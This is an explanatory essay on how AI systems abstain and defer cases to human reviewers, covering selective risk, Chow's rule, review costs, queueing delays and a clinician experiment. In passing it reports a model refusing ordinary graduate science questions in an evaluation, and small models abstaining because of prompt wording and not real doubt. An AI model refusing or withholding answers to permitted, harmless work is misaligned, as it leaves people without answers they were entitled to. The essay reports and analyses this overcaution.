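# Who pays when an AI system abstains on half its inputs

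## What abstention is and where the declined cases go

In machine learning, abstention is when a system declines to give an output for an input. Engineers build it into classifiers, diagnostic software and language models so that these systems answer only when they are likely to be right. If a declined case goes to a person or another system for a decision, the abstention is called a deferral. The person who decides the case is the reviewer. The organisation that runs the system is the deployer, and it usually employs the reviewer.

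In a hypothetical set of 10,000 cases, a system answers 5,000, gets 1% of those wrong (50 errors), and abstains on the rest. If it had answered the rest too, it would have got 15% of them wrong, adding 750 errors and bringing its overall error rate to 8%. The vendor can truthfully advertise an error rate of 1%, but someone still has to decide the 5,000 declined cases, including 4,250 that the system would have got right.

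### Coverage, selective risk and the threshold

Coverage is the share of all inputs that the system answers, here 50%. Selective risk is the error rate on answered cases only, here 1%. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) defines both formally, using a selection function that equals 1 when the system answers and 0 when it abstains. Coverage is the average of that function over all inputs, and selective risk is the average loss on answered inputs. Selective risk excludes declined cases, so the answers the system withheld could be arbitrarily bad without changing it.

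Most systems abstain when a confidence score falls below a set level, called the abstention threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score ranks cases sensibly, lowers selective risk as well. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) credits the curve to El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2010 work. The 10,000 cases give two points on such a curve, 8% risk at full coverage and 1% at half coverage.

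Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, moved a real threshold. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and ranked labelled images by the network's confidence. They then searched for the threshold that would keep the error rate below a chosen target with 99.9% probability. On about 5,000 held-out images they got these results:

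| Error target | Error on answered images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 3% | 2.61% | 89.7% |
| 4% | 3.80% | 93.2% |
| 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |
| 6% | 5.72% | 97.8% |

With no abstention, the network misclassified about 6.5% of images. Tightening the target error rate from 6% to 5% lowered the actual error rate by 0.86 points and coverage by less than two points, while tightening it from 2% to 1% lowered the error rate by 0.57 points and coverage by six. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the same diminishing returns in the general theory. When a system already abstains often, each further case it declines is therefore more likely to be one it would have got right.

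The curve also depends on how good the confidence score is. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores at 60% coverage. The error rate on the answered images was 10% with one score and more than 20% with the other.

A model that abstains on half its inputs can still be unreliable on the half it answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no answer to 52% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, a right answer to 22% and a wrong one to 26%. Its coverage was therefore 48%, and its selective risk, the share of its answers that were wrong, was about 54%. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% and was wrong on 75%, so the newer model still gave far fewer wrong answers. Models have improved a great deal since, but the most accurate model is not necessarily the one that best balances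 accuracy with restraint. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the AA-Omniscience knowledge test, at 68%, while Gemini 4 Carbon has the best overall score, which penalises wrong answers.

### Chow's rule

The curve shows the available trade-offs but not which one to choose. The classic rule for choosing, from C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), is to abstain when the expected cost of an error exceeds a fixed cost of abstaining. Let an error cost 1 and an abstention cost *c*, and let *p* be the probability that the system's answer is right. Answering costs 1 − *p* on average, so the system should answer when *p* is above 1 − *c* and abstain when it is below. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of *c* = 0.2, where the system answers only when *p*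 is above 0.8. A deployer who chooses that threshold treats five abstentions as costing the same as one error.

The rule applies case by case, so the relevant error probability is that of the borderline case, not the average. If the confidence score ranks the 10,000 cases correctly, the case at the threshold has an error probability between 1% and 15%. Whoever set that threshold has in effect judged an abstention to be between 1% and 15% as bad as an error.

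Few deployers state a cost for abstention. Geifman and El-Yaniv illustrate the difficulty with an autopilot that disengages itself. It is easier to fix a maximum error rate or the share of cases that the system must handle. Franc and colleagues proved that these approaches lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, in which the system answers when the expected risk is below a cut-off and declines when it is above. A hospital that demands "no more than 1% errors", or says that its staff can take half the cases, has therefore set a cost for abstention implicitly. Sayin, Yang and colleagues make a related point in *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*, which is that buyers who compare models on accuracy alone have implicitly set the relative cost of errors to zero.

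The risk-coverage curve requires only that confidence scores rank answers correctly, but Chow's rule also requires the scores to be calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Sayin and colleagues found that poor calibration can make a complex model less useful in practice than a simple, decades-old one.

A user can tell a language model in words what threshold to use. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that tests which score only accuracy reward guessing. They propose putting a scoring rule in the prompt that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for an abstention. Answering then gives the higher expected score exactly when the probability of being right exceeds *t*, which is Chow's rule again.

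Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters follow the rule. With *t* at 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, moving *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the abstentions came mostly from the wording. These are small models. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tried did abstain more as *t* rose, though at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that never answered. Training may fix this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports a single model that learned to behave differently for different stated targets. Until such training is common, a high abstention rate is poor evidence that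 a language model is declining the right questions.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every abstention, but reviewers are better at some cases than others. Under the older method, training adds up the system's loss on each case it answers and a constant penalty for each case it passes on. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the constant with the loss of the person who takes the case, and called the method learning to defer. Training then pushes the system to pass on the cases where that person is likely to do better, which are not always the cases where its own confidence is low. The two methods coincide if the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case, as it would be for a reviewer who never erred.

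Madras and colleagues give the example of software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Suppose the software is bad at spotting melanomas without pigment. With a fixed penalty for abstaining, it should defer those cases. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, deferral adds errors, and the software should answer despite its low confidence. Likewise, if a reviewer is biased against some group of people, a less biased system should defer fewer of that group's cases. They tested the idea on partly synthetic data with simulated reviewers, because records of real decisions were hard to get.

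If the reviewers also erred on 15% of the deferred cases, they and the system together would be wrong on 8% of the 10,000 cases, the same rate as if the system had answered them all.

Later work includes the reviewer's fee in the calculation. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) starts from a formulation in which each available expert has an expected loss from errors plus a known consultation fee, and the best policy sends the case to the expert with the lowest total. The paper extends this to information the expert might need, such as extra details of a suspicious transaction. Buying that information is worthwhile only if it reduces the expert's expected loss by more than it costs.

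All of this assumes that the reviewer's behaviour and availability stay constant. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists changes in expert behaviour and limits on experts' availability among the things its analysis leaves out. It also warns of unclear accountability when a model and a human share a decision. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies busy reviewers whose verdicts arrive late. The system in that paper learns only from the cases it defers, since nobody reviews the others. This is a problem in real deployments generally, where reviewers record the right answer for deferred cases but often nobody records it for the cases the system answers.

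A deployer would have to work out even the 15% in the example. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* that the joint accuracy of the system and reviewers does not show how much deferring contributed. If the deployer can obtain the system's answers on deferred cases, it can compare them directly with the reviewers' answers. Otherwise, it can only compare cases just on either side of the deferral threshold, and the result holds only for cases near that threshold.

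### Four situations under one name

People use the word abstention for several situations, and the declined case needs something different in each.

Chow's rule addresses low confidence, where the input is of a familiar kind but the evidence in it supports more than one answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls abstaining on such inputs ambiguity rejection. More training data may not resolve the ambiguity, because the two classes can overlap on every feature the system receives. A reviewer is most useful here if he has information the system lacks, such as the patient's history.

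A system can also decline an input because it is unlike anything in the training data, which Hendrickx and colleagues call novelty rejection. The causes they list include broken sensors, gradual drift in the incoming data and inputs designed to mislead. A model can be badly wrong on such inputs, so engineers often put a separate filter in front of it that checks only how closely an input resembles the training set. This filter may decline cases that a reviewer would find easy.

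Some inputs are no use to anyone. Screening programmes, for example, call a retinal photograph ungradable when it is too blurred to assess. *RefusalBench* (2025) catalogues similar problems in text, such as a document that gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million, or one that never names the chief executive the question is about. Sending these inputs to a reviewer achieves little unless the reviewer can get a better one, which for a retinal photograph may mean the patient has to come back.

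A system refuses by policy when its developer has decided that it should not answer, usually for safety or privacy reasons, even if it could. The declined request may go to another model instead of a person. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the evaluation company Vals AI in which Claude Opus 4.8 retried the questions that Claude Fable 5 refused. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with these retries and 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. Opus 4.8 therefore correctly answered more than a third of the questions, and those answers counted toward Fable 5's higher score.

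A published abstention rate can combine cases declined for different reasons. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) sorts language models' abstentions by whether the question is answerable, whether the model is confident and whether answering would conflict with human values. A clear failure on any one of these is enough for the system to decline. A deployer who sees only the total cannot tell whether to add reviewers, improve the cameras or change the policy.

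### When the only answer is "normal"

Triage systems have an even narrower range of outputs. A classifier with two thresholds, like the one Madras and colleagues describe, outputs "no" below the lower threshold and "yes" above the upper one, and defers everything in between. Triage software often keeps only the lower threshold. It closes cases below that threshold as "normal" or "not relevant" and sends all the others to a person, including those whose scores strongly suggest disease or an important document.

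A system that only clears negatives defers obvious positives too, so its deferral rate is a poor guide to how uncertain it is. Every error among the cases it answers is a false negative, such as a scan cleared when the patient was ill or a relevant document set aside. A selective risk of 1% can also mean very little. If 1% of the people in a screening programme have the disease, software that cleared half of everyone screened at random would be wrong on about 1% of the cases it cleared. The share of ill people it clears by mistake is more informative.

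### Who can bear a cost

Sayin and colleagues write that, in their experience, most business uses of AI filter predictions by confidence in this way. Their example is customer support, where software guesses what a customer wants and starts an automated process. Handing the customer to a human agent is disappointing for the company, but starting the wrong process is worse. In their diagram of a typical workflow, a declined case goes either to a human or to a default action, so some declined cases never reach a person.

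The deployer pays for review and is responsible for the service as a whole. The reviewer takes the deferred cases and is blamed when a hard one goes wrong. The person whose case is deferred may wait longer or have to supply a new image or document. A person who gets a wrong answer from the system is harmed by the error and may not learn that no human looked at the case. The vendor may have promised a level of accuracy or coverage, and whether it bears any of the cost depends on the contract and the law.

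## What a deferred case costs, and when the queue grows

The deployer pays for a review of each deferred case, and the reviewer may still get it wrong. Suppose that in the 10,000-case example a review costs $10, an error costs $200 whoever makes it, and reviewers err on 8% of the cases they receive. If the system answered everything, it would make 800 errors, costing $160,000. If it abstains on half, it makes 50 errors and the reviewers make 400. Those 450 errors cost $90,000 and the 5,000 reviews cost $50,000, for a total of $140,000.

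Abstention saves $20,000 here and prevents 350 errors. However, reviewers now make 400 of the 450 remaining errors, and the vendor's advertised 1% error rate excludes those 400.

### The rule for a single case

Let *m* be the probability that the model is wrong about a case, *h* the probability that the reviewer would be wrong about it, *L* the cost of an error and *r* the cost of a review. Answering costs *mL* on average, and deferring costs *r* + *hL*. Deferring is cheaper when *m* − *h* > *r*/*L*, so the system should defer when the model's error probability exceeds the reviewer's by more than the review cost divided by the error cost.

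With a $10 review and a $200 error, that margin is 5 percentage points. Reviewers who err 8% of the time should get only the cases that the model has more than a 13% chance of getting wrong. This is Chow's rule again, with the cost of abstaining calculated from the reviewers' fee and error rate (0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13).

The average deferred case in the example passes the test, since 15% is 7 points above 8%, but the system may still have deferred some cases it should have kept. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of error on 2,500 of the deferred cases and a 25% chance on the other 2,500. Reviewing a riskier case saves $24 after the fee, while reviewing a safer one loses $16, because the reviewer costs $10 and is also more likely than the model to be wrong. Deferring only the riskier 2,500 would cut the total cost from $140,000 to $100,000 and the errors from 450 to 375.

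The answer also depends on whose costs go into *L*. If the deployer loses $50 on each error and the customer bears the other $150, full automation costs the deployer $40,000 and abstention costs it $72,500. The deployer would save money by ending review, even though that would raise the total cost to everyone by $20,000.

### How accurate the reviewers must be

The example is sensitive to the reviewers' error rate:

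| Reviewers' error rate | Total errors | Cost of errors | Cost of review | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 800 | $160,000 | $0 | $160,000 |
| 0% | 50 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| 8% | 450 | $90,000 | $50,000 | $140,000 |
| 10% | 550 | $110,000 | $50,000 | $160,000 |
| 12% | 650 | $130,000 | $50,000 | $180,000 |
| 15% | 800 | $160,000 | $50,000 | $210,000 |

Abstention loses money once reviewers err on more than 10% of deferred cases, which is the model's 15% error rate on those cases minus the 5-point margin. Between 10% and 15%, abstention still reduces errors, but each prevented error costs more than $200. Above 15%, it loses money and adds errors.

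Sending cases to reviewers raises overall accuracy only if the reviewers are right more often than the model on those cases, as Yu, Liu and Zhang show in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026). Their case study uses a model that predicts from weather and river flow whether the Columbia River is warmer than 18°C, which can harm migrating salmon. They weight a missed warm day 100 times as heavily as a review and a false alarm three times as heavily, ratios they call illustrative. The model was right on 92.7% of 1,208 test days. Their deferral rule sent 44% of the days to review, and the model was right on 93.05% of those, so reviewers had to beat that figure. In simulations, reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy to 91.3%, while reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

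The unequal costs of errors explain why the model was no worse on the deferred days than on the rest. With a perfect reviewer, the rule defers a day that the model classifies as safe if the chance of error is above 1%, but defers a day that it classifies as too warm only if the chance is above 33%. Reviewers see many predictions that are very probably right, because the few wrong ones would be so expensive.

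The case study also shows how much the choice of comparison matters. With no deferral and the usual 50% cut-off, the model's errors cost as much as about 2.6 reviews a day. The deferral rule cut this by 78%, to 0.567, assuming perfect reviewers. But Yu and colleagues also tried a fully automatic version that raised the alarm at a lower probability, and it cost 0.596, so nearly all of the saving was available without reviewers. Chow's simpler rule cost less than either, at 0.416, and sent only 31% of days to review. One older rule of thumb sent 75% of days to review and cost 1.244, more than reviewing every day would have.

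Deferral did much worse than the automatic alarm when reviewers were poor. With reviewers who were right 70% of the time, the deferral rule cost 1.994 a day, or 1.563 if it accounted for their error rate and deferred less. These simulated reviewers were equally likely to err on every case, but real reviewers may do worse on the hard cases that a system defers.

### The most a review is worth

The most a deployer should be willing to pay for a review is the cost of the errors that deferral prevents, divided by the number of deferred cases. In the 10,000-case example this is $14, or $30 if the reviewers never erred.

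*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) derives this break-even fee and estimates it on 15 public datasets, including ones on card fraud and truck failures. The costly outcome is rare in most of them. With the cost of a false alarm fixed at 1, the break-even fee rose from 0.82 to 4.35 as the cost of a miss rose from 5 to 50. Deferral saved money as long as reviewers erred on fewer than 18% of cases.

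Their systems use conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set contains the true label at a chosen rate, here 90%. The system answers when the set has exactly one label and defers otherwise. Because the guarantee holds only on average, the rate can be much lower for rare cases, such as people with the rare condition or the fraudulent charge. In these tests, the set contained the true label for only 30.5% of rare cases. Using a separate threshold for each class raised that figure to 92.2%, but it also raised the share of deferred cases from 12.5% to 38.3%, giving reviewers about three times as much work. A further variant, designed to control costs, deferred 71.9%.

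The savings that Singh and colleagues report are harder to rely on. They list an average cost of 0.021 per case for the variant that deferred 71.9% of cases. That figure cannot include review fees, which would average 0.36 per case at 0.5 per review. Elsewhere they give the variant's cost at that fee as 0.313, compared with 0.510 for a system that never defers. Their summary, however, lists the same non-deferring system at 0.340.

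### Limited review budgets

Most deployers cannot review every case that passes the test. Yu and colleagues prove that the best use of a limited budget is to review cases in order of expected saving, highest first, until the budget runs out or the saving reaches zero. Each extra review then saves no more than the one before, so doubling the number of reviewers less than doubles the saving unless the added cases are as risky as the first ones.

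It is important to stop reviewing when checking another case would save nothing. A manager who requires staff to review exactly half of all cases, to keep them busy or to satisfy a policy, will make them review cases that cost more to check than to leave alone. On the river data, no single ranking method gave the lowest cost at every review rate from 5% to 50%, so a ranking that suits a small review team may need changing when the team grows.

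### Judging the whole workflow

Many organisations set a target, such as 95% of cases decided correctly, instead of putting a price on errors. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from the data and evaluation company Scale AI, describes an evaluation built around such targets, which tests the AI system and its reviewers together. Reliability is the share of cases the system answers times its accuracy on them, plus the share it defers times the reviewers' accuracy on those. The procedure, called READY, uses one set of cases to find the confidence threshold that meets the target with the least review, then tests the same threshold on new cases. A system qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence interval for reliability is above the target.

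One study tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. One audit asked whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system searched the record, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the development cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. But to qualify at a 76% target, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to review and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. At $10 a review, GPT-5.4's additional reviews cost $9,600 per 10,000 cases. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, so it sent fewer correct answers to review.

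Two other systems show how this can go wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, so it had no workable threshold and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person. GLM-5.2 needed review on only 10.9% of cases and reached an estimated 76.2%, but the lower end of its interval was 72.5%. Better reviewers could not have fixed that because they saw too few cases.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, that reviewers get 90% of deferred cases right, and they acknowledge how much depends on this. Under that assumption, no target above 90% was reachable, however good the AI system. Sonnet 5 would still have qualified with reviewers who were right 67.7% of the time, while GPT-5.6-Luna needed 89.0%. When they lowered the assumption to 80% and chose new thresholds, nine of the 16 systems had to send every case to review to meet the 76% target, up from one.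 Across all the targets they tried, the average share of cases under review rose from 53.0% to 76.3%.

Under a fixed reliability target, worse reviewers get more cases, because each review adds less and the system needs more of them to reach the target. The cost rule recommends sending worse reviewers fewer cases, and in the river study the share sent to reviewers with 70% accuracy fell from 44.0% to 36.8%. If heavy workloads also tire reviewers, as Singh and colleagues warn, the extra cases under a fixed target could cause more errors, which would then require even more review. A deployer with a fixed target should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy on deferred cases before choosing a threshold.

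Stricter definitions of success also increase the share of cases under review. When Chatrath and colleagues also counted correct verdicts as failures if the system had made a serious mistake in reaching them, the average share rose from 53.0% to 69.8%.

### Deferral by reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and they tend to write more when a question is hard for them, so the length of the working is another signal for deferral. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, used it as their measure of doubt. To defer 10% of questions, for instance, they chose the 10% with the longest working. They tested three models on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

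For Qwen3 235B-A22B, deferring 7.5% of questions cut the error rate on the rest from 2.8% to below 1%. The model deferred about 38 questions and avoided at least ten of its 14 errors, but at least 24 of the 38 would have been right without review. DeepSeek R1's error rate fell from 5.8% to about 3% when it deferred 20%, with most of the gain coming from the first 7.5%. OpenAI's o3 did not improve. Zellinger and Thomson suspect that OpenAI had optimised o3's reasoning in a way that weakened the link between the length of its reasoning and its doubt. All three models are now well behind the frontier, and the o3 result suggests that deployers need to check reasoning length as a signal again for each new model.

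The signal also arrives late, because the model has to finish reasoning first. Qwen3 took an average of 126 seconds per question, so the researchers put a faster model, Llama 3.1 405B, before it. Llama took 12 seconds and estimated the probability that its own answer was right. It answered when that probability was high, passed the question to Qwen3 when it was moderate, and sent the question straight to a person when it was low, which the researchers call failing fast.

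When the fast model handled 60% of questions, response times fell by 37% for DeepSeek R1 and 38% for Qwen3, and DeepSeek's running costs fell by 46%. Accuracy on answered questions, averaged over deferral rates from 0% to 20%, fell from 96% to 91% for DeepSeek and from 99% to 93% for Qwen3. These are large drops in a setting where the aim was an error rate close to zero.

The time savings were also smaller than simple averaging predicts. With the fast model handling half the questions, Qwen3's average time should have fallen by about 40%, but it fell by 28% because the fast model had taken the easy questions and the rest needed more time than average from the reasoning model. Zellinger and Thomson call this latency drag.

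The response times leave out the slowest part of the system, the human expert, who is assumed to answer every question instantly and correctly. Deferred cases probably take people longer too. If each takes 20% longer than an ordinary case, a team that clears 60 ordinary cases an hour will clear only 50 deferred ones.

### Waiting for a reviewer

Suppose 100 cases arrive each hour and the reviewers can clear 60 deferred cases an hour between them. The simplest queueing model treats the reviewers as one fast reviewer, with cases arriving at random and review times varying at random. The average time from deferral to decision, in hours, is then 1 divided by capacity minus arrivals:

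| Abstention rate | Deferred cases per hour | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 6 minutes |
| 55% | 55 | 12 minutes |
| 58% | 58 | 30 minutes |
| 59% | 59 | 1 hour |
| 60% | 60 | grows without limit |

Queues form even when reviewers have time to spare, because cases arrive in bunches. As deferrals approach 60 an hour, reviewers have less time to clear one bunch before the next arrives. Moving the abstention rate from 50% to 58% gives reviewers 16% more work but makes people wait five times as long, which a manager who looks only at workload could easily miss.

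Each deferral also delays other people. The average number of cases in the system is the arrival rate divided by the spare capacity (capacity minus arrival rate), which is five cases at 50 arrivals an hour and 29 at 58. The slope of that formula is the total waiting time that one more deferral adds across the queue, which is 36 minutes at 50 arrivals an hour and 15 hours at 58.

The cost rule can include waiting time. If an hour's wait costs each person $1, one more deferral costs $10.60 when reviewers receive 50 cases an hour and $25 when they receive 58. Dividing these figures by the $200 error cost gives required margins of 5.3 and 12.5 points. The average deferred case has a margin of 7 points, so it is worth deferring at 50 cases an hour but not at 58, whereas a fixed abstention threshold would give the same decision at both rates.

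According to Singh and colleagues, for a queue to be stable, the arrival rate times the abstention rate must be lower than the number of reviewers times the speed of each. When it isn't, they propose allowing the system a higher error rate so that it defers less. This shortens the queue but shifts the burden from people who wait to people who receive wrong answers.

### Unfamiliar data and busy reviewers

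A deployer usually sets the abstention threshold using past data. When the incoming data change, more inputs look unfamiliar, confidence scores may fall, and the system defers more cases at the same threshold. The events behind such changes, such as a new kind of fraud or a disease outbreak, often create further work for reviewers because they can increase the total number of cases and because unfamiliar cases take longer to review. Someone may also deliberately flood the system with inputs.

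These effects multiply. In the queueing example, raising the abstention rate from 50% to 55% doubles the average wait to 12 minutes, and so does raising arrivals from 100 to 110 an hour. Together they produce 60.5 deferrals an hour, more than the reviewers can clear.

When Yu and colleagues moved their model to ten other river stations, the share of days it deferred rose from 44% to 100%. They had added a check that treats any input far from the training data as having at least a 50% chance of error, and it flagged every day at every station. In the queueing example, a 100% deferral rate would make the backlog grow by 40 cases an hour.

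Deferring less would not have helped, because the model was wrong on 34% to 83% of days at the new stations. Chow's rule, which depends on the model's own confidence, deferred only 8% to 36% of days and never had the lowest cost. Reviewing all days had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, assuming perfect reviewers in unlimited number. When reviewers were right 95% of the time and reviewed exactly half the days, the extra check brought the cost to 1.773 a day, compared with 1.865 with no review. The check could detect an unfamiliar river but was little help in identifying which days most needed review. New training data would help a system in that position more than reviewers would.

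### Choosing which cases join the queue

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study how to ration review when both the workload and the number of reviewers keep changing. They cite Facebook's figures for spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million per reviewer. In their model, the AI decides at once whether to keep or remove each new post and whether to queue it for review. The decision to keep or remove stands until a reviewer gets to the post, so if the AI was wrong, a delay leaves a harmful post up or a harmless one down for longer.

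They first show why simple policies fail. Suppose one post arrives in each period and reviewers clear one every two periods on average. If the AI sends nothing to review, the reviewers sit idle. If it sends everything, the queue keeps growing until reviewers are reading posts that nobody looks at any more. A fixed threshold can also leave reviewers idle, since for a time all of the incoming posts may fall on the side that the AI handles itself.

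Their rule has the AI admit a post to the review queue if the expected harm from never reviewing it, multiplied by a fixed weight, is at least as large as the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The expected harm is the expected loss per period from the AI's best guess times the number of periods in which people will see the post. The weight is 1 divided by the square root of the product of the number of types and the longest lifetime of any post.

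For example, suppose two types of post both stay in view for 200 periods, which makes the weight 0.05. Posts of the first type are equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and a wrong decision loses 1 per period. The expected loss is 0.5 per period, or 100 over the post's lifetime, and multiplying by the weight gives 5. The AI therefore admits such a post when five or fewer of its type are waiting. Posts of the second type are harmful 95% of the time, so removing one is wrong 5% of the time and the weighted loss is 0.5. The AI admits such a post only when no others of its type are waiting. When a reviewer becomes free, they take the oldest post from the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed.

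The rule uses the length of the queue to set how much weight to give the reviewers' time, with more weight when they are busy and less when they are not. This also limits each type's queue, to six posts for the first type in the example. Lykouris and Weng prove that the rule's loss, beyond what limited capacity makes unavoidable, grows with the square root of the longest lifetime. Under the simple policies, it can grow in direct proportion to that lifetime. If posts stay in view 100 times longer, the extra loss grows about 10 times under their rule and up to 100 times under the others. No fixed, non-random rule can improve on the square-root growth.

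The rule keeps the queue short by turning away uncertain posts, which then permanently keep the AI's first guess, even when it was little better than chance. Two people who write nearly identical posts can get different treatment because one posted in a busy hour, and neither will know. The proofs also assume that reviewers never err. If reviewers can make mistakes, admitting a post would help less, and the AI should presumably admit fewer.

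Turning posts away also deprives an AI that is still learning of training data, because it gets the right answer only for posts that someone reviews. Lykouris and Weng construct a case in which text posts keep the reviewers so busy that they never review a video. With no reviewed videos to learn from, the AI keeps every video up, although 95% of them are harmful. They propose a separate queue for posts that are mainly useful as training data. It holds one post at a time, and reviewers take that post first. People with ordinary deferred posts therefore wait slightly longer, but the AI's later decisions improve.

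## How people judge the cases the system passes to them

The calculations so far treat a reviewer's error rate as fixed, as do most simulated tests of abstention. In these tests, a researcher takes decisions that people made without AI and the AI's outputs on the same cases, then uses the human decision wherever the AI would have abstained. The combined figure is right only if people who know that the AI has abstained decide exactly as they would without AI.

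Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on hospital clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested it on members of the public in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. In both experiments, people decided differently when they knew the system had abstained. The clinicians left more disease untreated, and the members of the public got better at spotting animals in photographs.

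### Clinicians told that the AI defers

Jabbour and colleagues recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states, nearly all of them in hospital medicine, for an online survey about acute respiratory failure. The usual causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Some patients have more than one of these diseases and others have none, so each case required three diagnoses and three treatment decisions (antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure, steroids for COPD). The 45 cases came from real patients, and at least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to determine the true diagnoses.

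Each clinician worked through nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, a model scored the likelihood of each disease from 0 to 100, using chest X-rays and other patient data. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see a version that withheld some scores and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. Clinicians in the second group could not continue until they confirmed that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the disease.

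The researchers knew the true diagnoses, so they could choose which predictions to withhold without relying on the model's confidence. They withheld 28 of the 135 predictions, and made about 11% of those 28 correct ones to imitate the imperfections of a real system. Jabbour and colleagues describe the mechanism as withholding every wrong prediction, but they also report an average accuracy of 91% for the other 107, which suggests that roughly ten wrong predictions were still shown.

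The table covers only the 28 predictions the researchers withheld from the second group. A false negative is a disease the clinician failed to treat or diagnose, and a false positive is a treatment or diagnosis for a disease the patient did not have. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cases without AI.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
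| Treatment: accuracy | 62% | 50%* | 55% |
| Treatment: false negatives | 31% | 41%* | 42%* |
| Treatment: false positives | 40% | 55%* | 41% |
| Diagnosis: accuracy | 63% | 53%* | 62% |
| Diagnosis: false negatives | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diagnosis: false positives | 28% | 44%* | 21% |

Wrong predictions clearly did harm because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Withholding those predictions returned false positives in treatment to the level without AI, but false negatives were higher. Of every 100 diseases present, clinicians who knew that the AI had abstained left 42 untreated, compared with 31 for clinicians without AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may do these patients more harm than overtreatment.

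The evidence on overall accuracy is weaker. The seven-point gap in treatment accuracy between no AI and abstention was not significant, and the researchers did not report a test of abstention's five-point gain over showing wrong predictions. Their preregistered main outcome was diagnosis, not treatment. Diagnostic accuracy recovered almost fully under abstention. Missed diagnoses rose by seven points, which was not significant, while false diagnoses fell by seven, so clinicians seem to have become more reluctant to diagnose a disease without becoming much less accurate. The same reluctance appeared in treatment decisions, but without a matching fall in false positives.

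The order of the cases could also have contributed, because every clinician did the cases without AI first. False negatives in treatment rose by about the same amount in both groups, as they would if clinicians became less inclined to treat as the survey went on. But on the 107 predictions that both groups saw, false negatives fell slightly, from 15% without AI to 13% and 11% with it. This is evidence against a general decline in willingness to treat, although the model's predictions, which were mostly correct, also helped reduce false negatives in those cases.

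Abstention still gave the best results overall. On those 107 predictions, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% in the group that saw every prediction and 83% in the abstention group. Weighting the two sets of predictions by size gives a rough overall accuracy of 73% with no AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with abstention. A hospital could see better average results from a system that abstains, while patients whose diseases it did not assess get worse care than they would with no AI.

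Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean "no disease", even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. They may also have given more weight to the diagnoses on screen because these came to mind more easily (availability bias). The survey cannot separate these explanations, but a version that withheld all three predictions for a patient might. Availability bias should disappear when there are no diagnoses on screen to draw attention, but clinicians who misread withheld predictions would still misread them.

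Experience with such tools may matter too. Among the 78 clinicians who had used a clinical decision support tool before, false negatives were 35% without AI and 37% under abstention. Among the other 181, they rose from 30% to 43%. Treatment accuracy returned to its starting level of 61% in the experienced group but fell from 64% to 55% in the inexperienced group.

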